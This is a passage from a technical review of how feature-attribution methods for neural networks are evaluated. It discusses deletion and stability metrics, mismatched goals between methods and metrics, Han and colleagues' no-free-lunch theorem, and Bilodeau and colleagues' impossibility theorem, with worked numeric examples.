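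Whether a method passes also depends on how one measures similarity. *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) argues that Integrated Gradients seemed to fail because of choices in the rank correlation and the visual comparison. Yeh and colleagues' results support this. After they randomised the last layer of an image network, the rank correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients maps was 0.18 with signed values and 0.61 with absolute values. Some similarity is legitimate, because Integrated Gradients gives zero to pixels that match the reference, whatever the network's weights.

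### Stability

Stability metrics measure how much an attribution changes when the input barely does. Yeh and colleagues' version, max-sensitivity, is

max-sensitivity = the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within a distance r of x

Max-sensitivity measures the sensitivity of the attribution, whereas output sensitivity concerns the model. Lower values are better, so any constant attribution, such as the same map for every image, gets the best possible score. Dividing all the attribution values by ten also divides max-sensitivity by ten, so a method can score better just because its values are smaller.

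An attribution may have to be unstable to be faithful. In the model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is 1 at x = 0.99 and 0 at x = 1.01, because the model's slope changes abruptly at 1. The additive contribution, with zero as the reference, changes only from 0.99 to 1. A stability metric would score the contribution higher here, although both methods compute their target quantities correctly.

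Yeh and colleagues recognise that max-sensitivity is only a partial measure, so they report it together with infidelity. They tested SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of many slightly noisy copies of the input. Applied to the gradient on handwritten digits, it cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The fall in infidelity justifies the smoothing, because a constant map would have reduced max-sensitivity even further. That fall depends on the perturbations they used, which moved each image towards a noisy reference. If the perturbations had been vanishingly small, no method could have achieved lower infidelity than the plain gradient.

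### Matching metrics to questions

| Metric | Ideal attribution | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion; comprehensiveness | the ranking whose removal lowers the output fastest; in a linear model, the order of the contributions | Which features does the output depend on most when we remove them in turn? |
| Insertion; sufficiency | the ranking that restores the output fastest | Which few features are enough to produce the output? |
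| Sensitivity-n, correlation version | for n = 1, occlusion up to scale and a constant; for larger n, scores whose group sums track the fall in output | How do the effects of removing different groups of n features compare? |
| Infidelity, vanishing perturbations | gradient | What would a slight change to a feature do? |
| Infidelity, removal of all features at once | any attribution that satisfies completeness, per unit of change | Do the scores account for the whole difference from the reference output? |
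| ROAR | the ranking that removes information about the label fastest | Where in the data is the information about the label? |
| Pointing Game | any map that peaks on the annotated object | Does the map point where people expect? |
| Randomisation check | any map that changes completely | Does the attribution depend on what the model learned? |
| Max-sensitivity | any constant map | How much does the attribution vary between nearly identical inputs? |

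## The argument against ranking all methods on one metric

Benchmarks usually score every attribution method on the same metric and declare the highest scorer the best. Wang and Wang argue that this can be unfair even when the experiment is flawless, because the metric may measure something other than what some of the methods compute. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every attribution method returns the same kind of object, a list with one number per input feature.
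2. This format does not fix what the numbers mean. A 5 next to a feature could be a rate of change or a share of the output.
3. A metric has to read the numbers in one particular way. A deletion test, for instance, treats the feature with the largest number as the one whose removal lowers the output most.
4. A metric therefore judges a method properly only if its reading of the numbers is compatible with what the method computes.

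Attribution methods are tempting to compare because their outputs share a format, so their numbers can always be matched one to one, even when they mean different things. Wang and Wang note that other kinds of explanation are harder to compare. For example, two methods might explain a prediction through concepts such as stripes or wheels, but if they use different sets of concepts, their outputs can't be matched in this way.

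The difference in meaning is easiest to see in the units. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a paper on neural networks in geoscience, points out that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output. If a model predicts rainfall from temperature, the gradient is in millimetres per degree and the contribution is in millimetres, so it makes no sense to ask which is larger. The paper also gives the example sin(X₁) + cos(X₂). At (0, 0) the output is 1, all of it from the cosine term, yet the output is sensitive only to X₁ because the cosine is flat there.

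One way to define "compatible" is that an attribution with no errors by its own standard also gets the best score on the metric. The attribution and the metric can still have different goals. In a linear model, for example, exact contributions get the best deletion score if the test uses the same reference input as they do, even though the test uses only their order. An exact gradient may not get the best score on that test.

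Wang and Wang draw a weaker and a stronger conclusion. The weaker one, that methods with different goals "should not always be evaluated together", follows from the four steps. The stronger one, in their closing recommendations, is that it is unreasonable to use universal metrics at all. This also requires that the methods share no more general goal. Han and colleagues describe eight of them as approximating the model near the input, which would be such a goal.

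### A three-feature example

For the model f = 5a + 2b − c and the input a = 0.2, b = 3, c = 4, the output is 1 + 6 − 4 = 3. Because the model is linear, we can compute both kinds of attribution exactly, so approximation error can't make either one score worse.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Contribution, measured from zero | 1 | 6 | −4 |

A deletion test sets features to zero one after another, starting with the highest attribution. In order of contribution, the features are b, a, c, and removing them takes the output from 3 to −3, −4 and 0. In order of gradient, they are a, b, c, and the output goes to 2, −4 and 0. The deletion score is the average output over the three removals, which is −2.33 for the contributions and −0.67 for the gradient. Lower is better, so the contributions score better on this test.

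A different test is to raise each feature by 0.1 in turn and check which attribution predicts the change in output. The output changes by 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. Multiplying the gradient by 0.1 gives exactly these numbers. Multiplying the contributions by 0.1 gives 0.1, 0.6 and −0.4, which is wrong for all three features, so the gradient does better on this test. The model, the input and the attributions are the same in both tests, yet a benchmark that used only one test would have shown a clear winner.

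The contributions would match the gradient on the second test if they were converted to the same units, but only because the model is linear. Dividing each contribution by the feature's distance from zero gives 1/0.2 = 5, 6/3 = 2 and −4/4 = −1, which is the gradient. This is a fair correction, and Yeh and colleagues use this rescaling for infidelity. In the earlier example 1 − exp(−5x), which is not linear, the same division leaves the contribution at 0.993, far from the slope of 0.034. Contributions and gradients therefore measure different things, even after the units are corrected.

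The result also depends on how we treat signs. If we ranked the contributions by absolute size, as many heatmaps do, the order would be b, c, a. The output would go from 3 to −3, then 1, then 0, and the deletion score would be −0.67, the same as the gradient's. The contributions would still be the right quantity for the test, but ignoring their signs would remove their entire advantage over the gradient.

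### Matching the reference input

The choice of replacement value can change which method wins a deletion test, and zero is only one option. Suppose the test instead sets a to 0.1, b to 2.9 and c to 1. With the gradient's order, the output goes from 3 to 2.5, then 2.3, then 5.3. With the order of the contributions measured from zero, it goes from 3 to 2.8, then 2.3, then 5.3. The output now falls faster with the gradient's order, so the gradient wins.

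The deletion test still rewards contributions, but now those measured from (0.1, 2.9, 1), which are 0.5, 0.2 and −3. They put the features in the order a, b, c, the same as the gradient, and would have tied with it. The contributions measured from zero lost because they use a different starting point. The gradient won only because a and b happen to move by the same amount. If the test had set b to 2 instead of 2.9, removing b would have lowered the output by 2 and removing a by only 0.5, and the gradient would have lost again.

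A fair comparison therefore has to match the reference input as well as the goal. Wang and Wang argue that nobody has justified any replacement value as truly uninformative, including blurring and generated content, so there is no established neutral reference to use for every method. The practical solution is to state the reference and recompute the contributions from it before running the test.

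Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed how much this can matter with a real language model. They compared three attribution methods on a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Leave-one-out is occlusion applied to single words. Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives, weighted by how likely they are. HEDGE scores a span of text by blanking out the rest of the sentence with padding. The researchers then scored all three with versions of the deletion test that differed in how they altered the text:

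| Attribution method | Delete the top words | Replace the top words with likely alternatives | Pad the unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Higher is better in every column, and each method scores highest on the test that most resembles its own procedure, though some of the margins are small. The padding test uses a different filler from the others, and it also alters the unimportant words rather than the important ones. Ju and colleagues designed it to favour HEDGE after HEDGE had come last on their other tests. The table therefore shows that a determined researcher can design a test that favours a chosen method, which is worrying, but it doesn't show how far results usually shift.

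Ju and colleagues argue that these tests are logically flawed because they use one attribution method as the ground truth for judging another. When the test deletes a single word, it is identical to leave-one-out. They conclude that researchers should not use such tests for quantitative comparisons at all, which goes too far. Deleting a word and running the model measures the model's behaviour, even when an attribution method produces the same number. The error is calling the result "faithfulness" without saying which change to the text it concerns.

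### Comparing methods at the same layer

A fair comparison also requires methods to explain the same portion of the network. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele) observes that researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the steps from that layer to the class score. Gradient-based methods usually start from the pixels and have to explain the whole network, which is much harder.

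To even this out, Rao and colleagues treat everything up to a chosen layer of the network as preprocessing and apply each method only to the rest. They tested methods at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer of two image networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. The inputs were grids of four photographs, and the score was the share of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the class being explained, so a uniform map would score 0.25. At the input, the gradient-based methods assigned positive values almost as readily outside the correct photograph as inside it. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM.

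For ResNet18, this near-tie is expected from the formulas. Only an average and a weighted sum separate the network's last convolutional layer from the class score, and together they are linear. On a linear function, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference equals gradient times input, and Grad-CAM gives the same map with the negative values removed. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from explaining only these final steps, which is easier than explaining the whole network. Some of it may also come from the coarseness of its maps. On VGG11, Rao and colleagues found that heavily blurred Integrated Gradients maps computed at the input pixels scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer.

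Using the same layer doesn't make the goals match, since the gradient and Integrated Gradients measure different things at any layer. A shared layer matters when a researcher wants to conclude that one formula is better than another. Someone who just wants a map that points to the right photograph can compare the maps whatever layers they come from.

### Earlier versions of the argument

In 2015, Samek and colleagues distinguished the two questions and then ranked methods designed for different questions on one metric. They compared gradient maps, LRP and the older deconvolution method using a deletion test on three large image datasets. LRP scored best, and they concluded that it better explains "what made a DNN arrive at a particular classification decision". That conclusion is reasonable, but the test gives no evidence that the gradient measures output sensitivity badly. The gradient maps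 were also at a disadvantage because they discarded signs, while LRP kept them.

Ancona and colleagues argued that evaluation should begin by defining the goal of an ideal attribution, and gave an example with two methods that both measure contributions. They explained a network's classification of a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, which is a good clue that the digit is a zero, and occlusion did not. Even so, removing pixels one at a time in occlusion's order lowered the output faster at first, and the order from Integrated Gradients overtook it only after about 20 pixels. A single summary score would have hidden this crossover, and which method scored better would have depended on where the test stopped.

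In 2019, Yeh and colleagues went further and reported the two kinds of attribution separately, writing that local and global explanations, in Ancona and colleagues' sense of the terms, "should be compared separately". However, they were separating attributions by their units. Their table of local attributions for handwritten digits gives an infidelity of 4.12 for the gradient, 2.75 for Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input, and 0.51 for their own method. The gradient was therefore compared with methods in the same units, but the perturbations were large, so the test still did not measure output sensitivity.

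Ju and colleagues describe two further errors in which a metric compares an attribution with the wrong thing. One is comparing it with human reasoning. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions, and the model still gave the same answer 64.0% of the time. For many of those answers, a correct attribution would give the question little weight, and a human annotator would mark that attribution wrong.

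The other error is to assume that an attribution is unreliable if it changes when the input barely does. To test this assumption, the researchers used a model that first selects some of the words and then classifies the text from those words alone, so its evidence is visible. They replaced about 10% of the words in each film-review sentence with near-synonyms, searching for replacements that changed the selection but not the predicted label. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version where the model selected entirely different words. Such switches may be rare in ordinary text, because the search looked for the worst case. But an attribution method that correctly reported one would score poorly on a stability metric.

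### Users with a fixed question

The most practical objection to Wang and Wang's argument is that users can judge a method by whether it suits their purpose, even if it was designed for a different one. Suppose someone wants to know which feature of the three-feature model lowers the output most when set to zero. The answer is b, which lowers it by 6. The gradient ranks a highest, but setting a to zero lowers the output by only 1. The user should reject the gradient for this purpose because it measures something else.

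A comparison is fair to a method if it checks whether the method's numbers are right about the quantity they are meant to measure. A test of fitness checks only whether the numbers help with the question someone has. Wang and Wang's rule that a metric "can reasonably evaluate an explanation only if their goals are compatible" is too strict, because read literally it would rule out tests of fitness. But they are right that a poor score shows only that a method is unfit for the question being asked, and doesn't settle its general quality. They come close to accepting tests of fitness when they urge researchers to worry less about whose explanations are superior and more about uses such as debugging.

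An experiment by Yeh and colleagues is a good example of how to test whether an attribution method suits its purpose. They made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people used attributions to judge which half the model had used. Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity by removing only one half or the other, so the metric and the task both tested which half the model had used. People were right 47% of the time with the gradient, 50% with a smoothed gradient, 53% with Integrated Gradients, and 88% with the attribution that minimised this version of infidelity.

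The gradient's different goal is not an objection to this test, because the question was fixed in advance and was the same for every method. But the result is narrow. The winning attribution was built around the two halves of the image, and its infidelity was guaranteed to be zero because there were thousands of pixel scores to adjust and only two removals to match. People can use it to tell whether the model used the picture, but the test gives no reason to trust it about which part of the bird mattered. The sample was also small, with 32 answers for each kind of attribution.

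An attribution method that suits a question on one dataset may not suit the same question on another. Gevaert and colleagues found that metric scores varied strongly between image datasets, and they recommend measuring performance for each use case instead of drawing general conclusions from benchmarks.

### Researchers who choose the test

Wang and Wang's argument might also seem too generous to the inventors of attribution methods. Many inventors claim, without qualification, to find the "important" features, and choose the deletion test themselves. Wang and Wang observe that many metrics were by-products of new methods, introduced to show those methods' advantages. Samek and colleagues, all five of whom helped invent LRP, extended a deletion test from the paper that introduced it.

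When researchers make a general claim and choose the test for it, a losing result counts against the claim. Suppose someone presents (5, 2, −1) as the importance of a, b and c, and offers deletion to zero as the evidence. The score of −0.67 against −2.33 then counts against that claim, even if they explain afterwards that they meant output sensitivity. They can make that narrower claim from then on, and it would be true.

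HEDGE is a real case of this kind. The paper that introduced it evaluated it by deleting the top-ranked words. When Ju and colleagues ran that test on their own classifier, HEDGE came last of the three methods, behind the much simpler leave-one-out. One classifier is not enough to settle which method is better, but it would be hard to defend HEDGE by calling deletion the wrong test, since the HEDGE paper used the same test.

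How much a poor score counts against a method therefore depends on what the researchers claimed the method shows. Simonyan and colleagues described their gradient maps as showing how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and a poor score on a deletion test doesn't refute that description. It would be evidence against a claim that the same maps show which pixels a classification depends on.

### Goals as excuses

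The most serious danger of this argument is that it could be used to excuse any failure. If a method does badly on one metric, its defenders can say it has a different goal, and they can say the same about the next metric. Some goal can be found to fit any output, since even random numbers perfectly meet the goal of reporting what a random number generator returned.

To prevent this, researchers should state the goal before the test, define it without reference to the method, and say what result would count as failure. The claim that (5, 2, −1) predicts the effects of small increases meets this standard. It would have failed if raising a by 0.1 had changed the output by 0.4 instead of 0.5. *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research needs firmer foundations, points to counterfactual explanations as an example to follow. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change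 to an input that would alter the prediction, so anyone can check whether the prediction changes and search for a smaller change that also alters it. The paper doesn't require a mathematical definition in every case, but it asks researchers to specify what they are explaining and to whom.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think most current methods "do not address well-defined problems". They want researchers to define the problem formally before deriving criteria of correctness, which would differ between uses. Their main complaint is that popular methods give importance to features that are statistically independent of the prediction target.

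Whether an attribution is wrong can depend on the question it is meant to answer. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, and another records only the same noise. A good model recovers the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. Someone looking for features that carry information about the signal should give the second sensor no credit, because its reading is independent of the signal. Someone asking how the model computes its output should give it a lot of credit, because the model needs it to remove the noise. Crediting the second sensor is therefore a mistake only if the question is about the data, and a researcher who has not said which question the attribution answers can claim success whether or not it credits that sensor.

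Grad-CAM most needs a stated goal because it has no defined target quantity. Its defenders can explain a bad deletion score by saying that the method is for localisation, and a map that misses the object by saying that the model used other parts of the image. Either reply might be true, but unless they commit before the test to either localising the object or showing what the model used, neither result can count against the method.

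## Mathematical limits on using one attribution for several questions

The best argument for a common standard is that eight popular methods may share a goal. Han and colleagues argue that all eight approximate the model near the input with a linear function. If so, a benchmark could rank them by how close their approximations are.

### Eight methods in one formula

Let x be the input and ξ a random disturbance. Adding ξ to x, or multiplying x by ξ, produces an altered input. Each method then returns the weights of

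g* = the linear g that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

E averages over a chosen distribution of altered inputs, called the neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures how far g is from f. Han and colleagues call a loss valid if its average is zero exactly when f and g agree on the whole neighbourhood. The eight methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss:

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
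|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus Gaussian noise, as the noise shrinks to nothing | slopes of f |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | slopes of f |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | x plus Gaussian noise | outputs of f |
| Integrated Gradients | x scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | slopes of f |
| Gradient times input | x scaled by a factor just below 1 | slopes of f |
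| LIME | random features set to zero, with more weight on inputs close to x | outputs of f |
| KernelSHAP, a way of estimating Shapley values | random features set to zero, with the Shapley weighting | outputs of f |
| Occlusion | one random feature set to zero | fall in the output of f |

When g has to match the slopes of f, the loss is the squared distance between their gradients. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so the best g has the average gradient of f over the neighbourhood. With Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad computes this average, which approaches the plain gradient as the noise vanishes. With scaling, taking each slope with respect to the scaling factor multiplies it by xᵢ, so the average is Integrated Gradients with a zero reference.

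Han and colleagues checked the derivations for seven of the methods on 100 test cases from each of two datasets. They computed each attribution once with a standard software library and once by fitting g. For each method, the two results were very close, as expected from the proofs.

Several well-known methods do not fit the formula. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, a similar method, can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, so their attributions can't be approximations of that function. Methods that discard signs, like the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, cannot recover a negative weight. Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM and two older image-attribution methods, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, arguing that these methods' attributions do not depend on the model in the right way.

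LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion also fit the shared goal only loosely, because their g is a function of the on/off switches, while f is a function of the features. Han and colleagues write that approximating a model of continuous inputs with a model of binary ones is not true function approximation. Occlusion fits worst because it has one weight for each single removal. It can therefore match every fall in output and bring the loss to zero for any model, even one that no linear function approximates well, which makes the loss invalid by the paper's definition.

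### The no-free-lunch theorem

Even if all eight methods approximate the model, they do so in different neighbourhoods, and a good fit in one doesn't guarantee a good fit in another. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any linear function can achieve over the whole input space. Han and colleagues proved that any explanation, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, has a loss of at least d in some other neighbourhood. They call this a "no free lunch theorem", after similar results about learning algorithms.

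The proof uses the input, anywhere in the space, where the explanation fits worst. The loss there is at least d, because no linear function has a smaller worst-case loss. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from x to that input.

For example, let f = x² for inputs between 0 and 1, and let the loss be the absolute error. The straight line with the smallest worst-case error is x − 1/8, which is never wrong by more than 1/8, so d = 1/8. The gradient at x = 1 gives the tangent 2x − 1, which is exact at x = 1 and almost exact nearby, but wrong by 1 at x = 0. The line x − 1/8 is wrong by 1/8 at both points, so which line is better depends on where we want to use it.

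The theorem is fairly weak. It concerns a single worst point, which may be far from any input the user cares about, and it gives no constraint for linear models, where d is zero. But it does show that looking for the best linear explanation of a nonlinear model makes no sense without specifying a neighbourhood. Once the neighbourhood and the loss are fixed, the formula gives the best explanation directly.

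### Three predictions from two numbers

One attribution can fail to answer several questions even when they are all about removing features from the same input. For example, with zero as the reference, the model f = ab outputs 2 at a = 1 and b = 2, and the output falls to 0 if we remove a, b or both. Occlusion therefore gives (2, 2), while the Shapley value splits the output equally, as it did for min(x₁, x₂), and gives (1, 1).

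We can use either attribution to predict the effect of a removal by adding up the scores of the removed features:

| Removal | Actual fall in output | Occlusion (2, 2) | Shapley value (1, 1) | Compromise (4/3, 4/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| a and b | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |

Occlusion predicts the single removals correctly but not the joint removal, and the Shapley value does the reverse. No pair of scores can predict all three removals correctly, because each score would have to be 2 and their sum would also have to be 2.

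The compromise in the last column has the smallest total squared error, 1.33 against 2 for the Shapley value and 4 for occlusion. A benchmark that averaged squared error over the three removals would rank it first, although it predicts none of them correctly. It is the best compromise only if the three removals matter equally. If the joint removal counts λ times as much as each single removal, the best score for each feature is (2 + 2λ)/(1 + 2λ), which moves from 2 towards 1 as λ grows. Every value between 2 and 1 is therefore optimal for some λ, which only the user can choose.

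The problem comes from having just one number per feature. A third number, −2, applied whenever both features are removed, would make all three predictions exact. But a model with 20 features has 190 pairs, and possibly interactions among larger groups too, so the full list of numbers soon becomes too long to read.

### Choosing a method by model recovery

Han and colleagues propose model recovery as a rule for choosing among methods. If the model is linear, the explanation should return that same model. For f = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d with continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights wᵢ and pass. The other five return the products wᵢxᵢ and fail. The paper therefore recommends the first three for continuous data and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for binary data. For features with several discrete values, it recommends designing a new method, because none of the eight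 passes.

For continuous data, this rule amounts to choosing output sensitivity over additive contribution. In Ancona and colleagues' investment example, an attribution of (1.05, 10) passes and one of (105,000, 10,000) fails, though the second correctly divides the final capital between its sources. Han and colleagues propose a small change to the loss that lets the failing gradient-based methods pass. The change removes the multiplication by the input from Integrated Gradients and turns gradient times input into the plain gradient, so the methods pass because they no longer measure contributions. The rule makes sense for someone who wants a simple substitute for the model that predicts its outputs for new inputs, but it is not a reason to reject contributions in general.

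The paper has a better argument against using on/off methods to learn how a continuous feature works. For f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1, with zero as the reference, the output is 0 whether the feature is on or off, so these methods give the feature a score of zero. They cannot reveal that the slope of f at x = 1 is −π.

A further experiment shows how the ranking of methods depends on the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, such as health spending, using 2,938 observations from the World Health Organization. For 100 test cases, they altered the features each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with smaller changes counting as better. When they set the features to zero, the five methods that return products for a linear model did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the gradient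 and SmoothGrad did best.

This reversal may be weaker evidence about nonlinear models than the theorem suggests. The network's mean squared error on test data was 0.0000823, only 16% below the 0.0000980 of a plain linear regression, so the network may have been close to linear. In a linear model, setting a feature to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, and adding noise changes it by wᵢ times the noise. The two tests would then favor the methods that compute wᵢxᵢ and wᵢ, respectively. The reversal supports matching the test to the question, but it would occur even in a linear model, where the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply. Han and colleagues report similar results for their other models and for a dataset of 9,871 applications for home-equity credit.

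### What an attribution reveals about nearby behaviour

The no-free-lunch theorem leaves open whether an attribution is reliable close to the input, where people most often use it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from an important class of methods may be unreliable there. The paper treats reading an attribution as a statistical test in which the user wants to know which of two groups a model belongs to, such as models whose output rises with feature j near x and models whose output falls. The user sees only the attribution and answers "rises" or "falls", possibly with some randomness.

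Specificity and sensitivity measure how good the user's rule is. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer for any model in the first group, and sensitivity is its lowest for any model in the second. (Sensitivity here is the statistical term, unrelated to output sensitivity.) Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "falls" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the attribution, so a rule is better than guessing only if their sum exceeds 1.

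The theorem covers every method with two properties. The first is completeness. The second, which the paper calls linearity, applies when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features. Each feature's attribution must then be what the method would give for that feature's function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. For all such methods, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

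specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

whatever rule the user applies to the attribution, provided two assumptions hold:

1. The feature can vary continuously in an interval around its current value, and at least some of the reference inputs have values outside that interval. If the reference is a training set, one such example is enough.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. It has to include models that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size with ReLUs meet this condition.

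Two models with a single feature show why the theorem is true. Both output 0 at the reference x′ = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. The first is the straight line f(x) = x. The second rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls in a straight line that passes through 1 at x = 1. By completeness, the attribution must be f(1) − f(0) = 1 for both models. But the slope at the input is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, so increasing x to 1.1 raises the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.9.

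Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 1 answers "rises" with probability p. The user is correct with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second. Specificity is at most p and sensitivity is at most 1 − p, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

Models that behave identically near the input can also have different attributions. If we change the straight line only below x = 0.5, so that it starts at −4 instead of 0, the attribution rises from 1 to 5 but the slope at the input stays the same.

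The general proof uses the same construction. For any behaviour near x and any attribution value, we can keep the behaviour fixed and change the model outside the interval until its average output over the reference inputs produces that value. If the model depends only on feature j, linearity and completeness fully determine the attribution. The problem is therefore that the attribution depends on the model's behaviour at the reference, which may be far from the input.

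The gradient does not depend on the reference, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that we can use it to determine perfectly whether the output changes appreciably within a small enough interval. Complete and linear methods cannot beat guessing even there. But how small the interval must be depends on the model. For any interval chosen in advance, a rich class contains a model that is flat at x and turns steeply upward before the interval ends, and its gradient at x is the same as that of a constant model. The gradient reliably gives the slope at the input, but it too is unreliable for questions about a wider region.

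### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. One is algorithmic recourse, which means advising people how to change a model's decision about them. The paper uses the simplest version, which is to determine whether the average output is higher when a feature goes up by a limited amount or when it goes down. The other is finding spurious features, such as the X-ray watermark, by checking whether the output changes at all when the feature does. For both tasks, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing.

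An attribution of zero does not mean that the model ignores a feature. The sine model above has an attribution of zero but a slope of −π. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a cancer study in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule for admitting patients to a trial had no effect on survival results. The theorem does not cover this case, because its first assumption requires a feature that varies and an admission rule is either applied or not. But the inference is still unsafe, because a Shapley value can be near zero when a rule helps in some combinations with other rules and harms in others.

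The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at how often attributions are misleading on average. They used models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the input x = 1. If n = 2 and the reference inputs have a mean of zero and a variance of 0.6, the slope at the input is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The attribution is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.5. The signs disagree when a is between these two values, which is the case for about 30% of the models.

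According to the paper, the error rate is between 25% and 50% whenever the average of xⁿ over the reference inputs lies between 0.5 and 1. This condition is not sufficient, because the error rate also depends on the mean of the reference inputs. For example, a single reference at 0.8 meets the condition, since the average of x² is 0.64, but the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models. A reference close to the input makes the attribution more informative about the slope.

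### Experiments on eight datasets

Networks trained on real data may be better behaved than the models in a proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME on eight datasets. Five were tables (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess endings, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone), and three were sets of images (handwritten digits, items of clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, and explained 20 test cases for each.

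They found the right answers by running the network while moving one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction, in 20 steps, and leaving the others unchanged. For recourse, they compared the average output after increases with the average after decreases. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of features. They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions, using 40 thresholds for what counted as a high score.

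SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably, and every method was close to guessing on images.

The recourse test was harder on SHAP and Integrated Gradients than it needed to be, because it counted a positive score as advice to raise the feature. A contribution can be negative even when the slope is positive. For f = 2x with a reference of 0 and an input of −1, the contribution is −2, but raising x still raises the output. The researchers had centred the tabular features, so a reference of zero was the average value and many inputs lay below it. They also ran Integrated Gradients with each feature's minimum as the reference. No input lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the contribution has the same sign as the slope. Integrated Gradients generally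 did better with this reference, which suggests that part of the poor result came from the test's rule for interpreting scores.

Dividing each score by the feature's distance from the reference, as Yeh and colleagues do for infidelity, would have made the test fairer. The theorem would still apply, because it covers any rule the user might choose, including this one. The image results are also hard to interpret. The gradient did no better than SHAP on images, so completeness alone can't explain the failure. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks for tabular data were simpler, which would make slopes a better guide to what happens when a feature changes by 10% of its range.

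### Querying the model directly

If the question is precise, one can often answer it by running the model on altered inputs, without computing an attribution at all. Bilodeau and colleagues work this out for spurious features. Suppose we want to know whether moving a feature by up to δ ever changes the output by ε or more, and we know that the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature. We try n random values within the interval and conclude that the model uses the feature if the output moves. This never raises a false alarm about a feature that has no effect, and it detects a real effect with probability

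1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The formula holds because L limits how fast the output can change. Changing by ε and returning takes an interval of at least 2ε/L, and a random value falls in an interval of that minimum length with probability 2ε/(Lδ). With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this probability is 0.4, and five queries detect the effect 92% of the time.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect over 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries. That is practical for a small model but not for every prediction of a large one, and searching all the pixels of a photograph this way is infeasible. The method also requires a value for L, which is hard to establish for a deep network. Each result applies only to the δ tested, so a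 different δ requires new queries.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem applies to rules that must work for every model in a rich class, including models that training might never produce, so it does not imply that attributions are usually wrong about nearby behaviour. Someone who knows that a model's output never falls when income rises can rule out half of the possible answers before looking at the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise write that beating random guessing requires additional assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm.

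The theorem is a strong argument against using contributions to answer questions about small changes, but it has no bearing on whether complete methods divide up the output correctly, which is their goal. In both one-feature models, the output rises by 1 between the reference and the input, and the attribution correctly equals that increase.

The theorem is about what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is wrong to say the theorem shows that the two properties "cannot coexist".

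### Rankings when features are correlated

Caraker and colleagues have an impossibility result of their own, in a preprint from May 2026. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values across a dataset. They consider three requirements for such a ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
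- It is stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained with a different random seed.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

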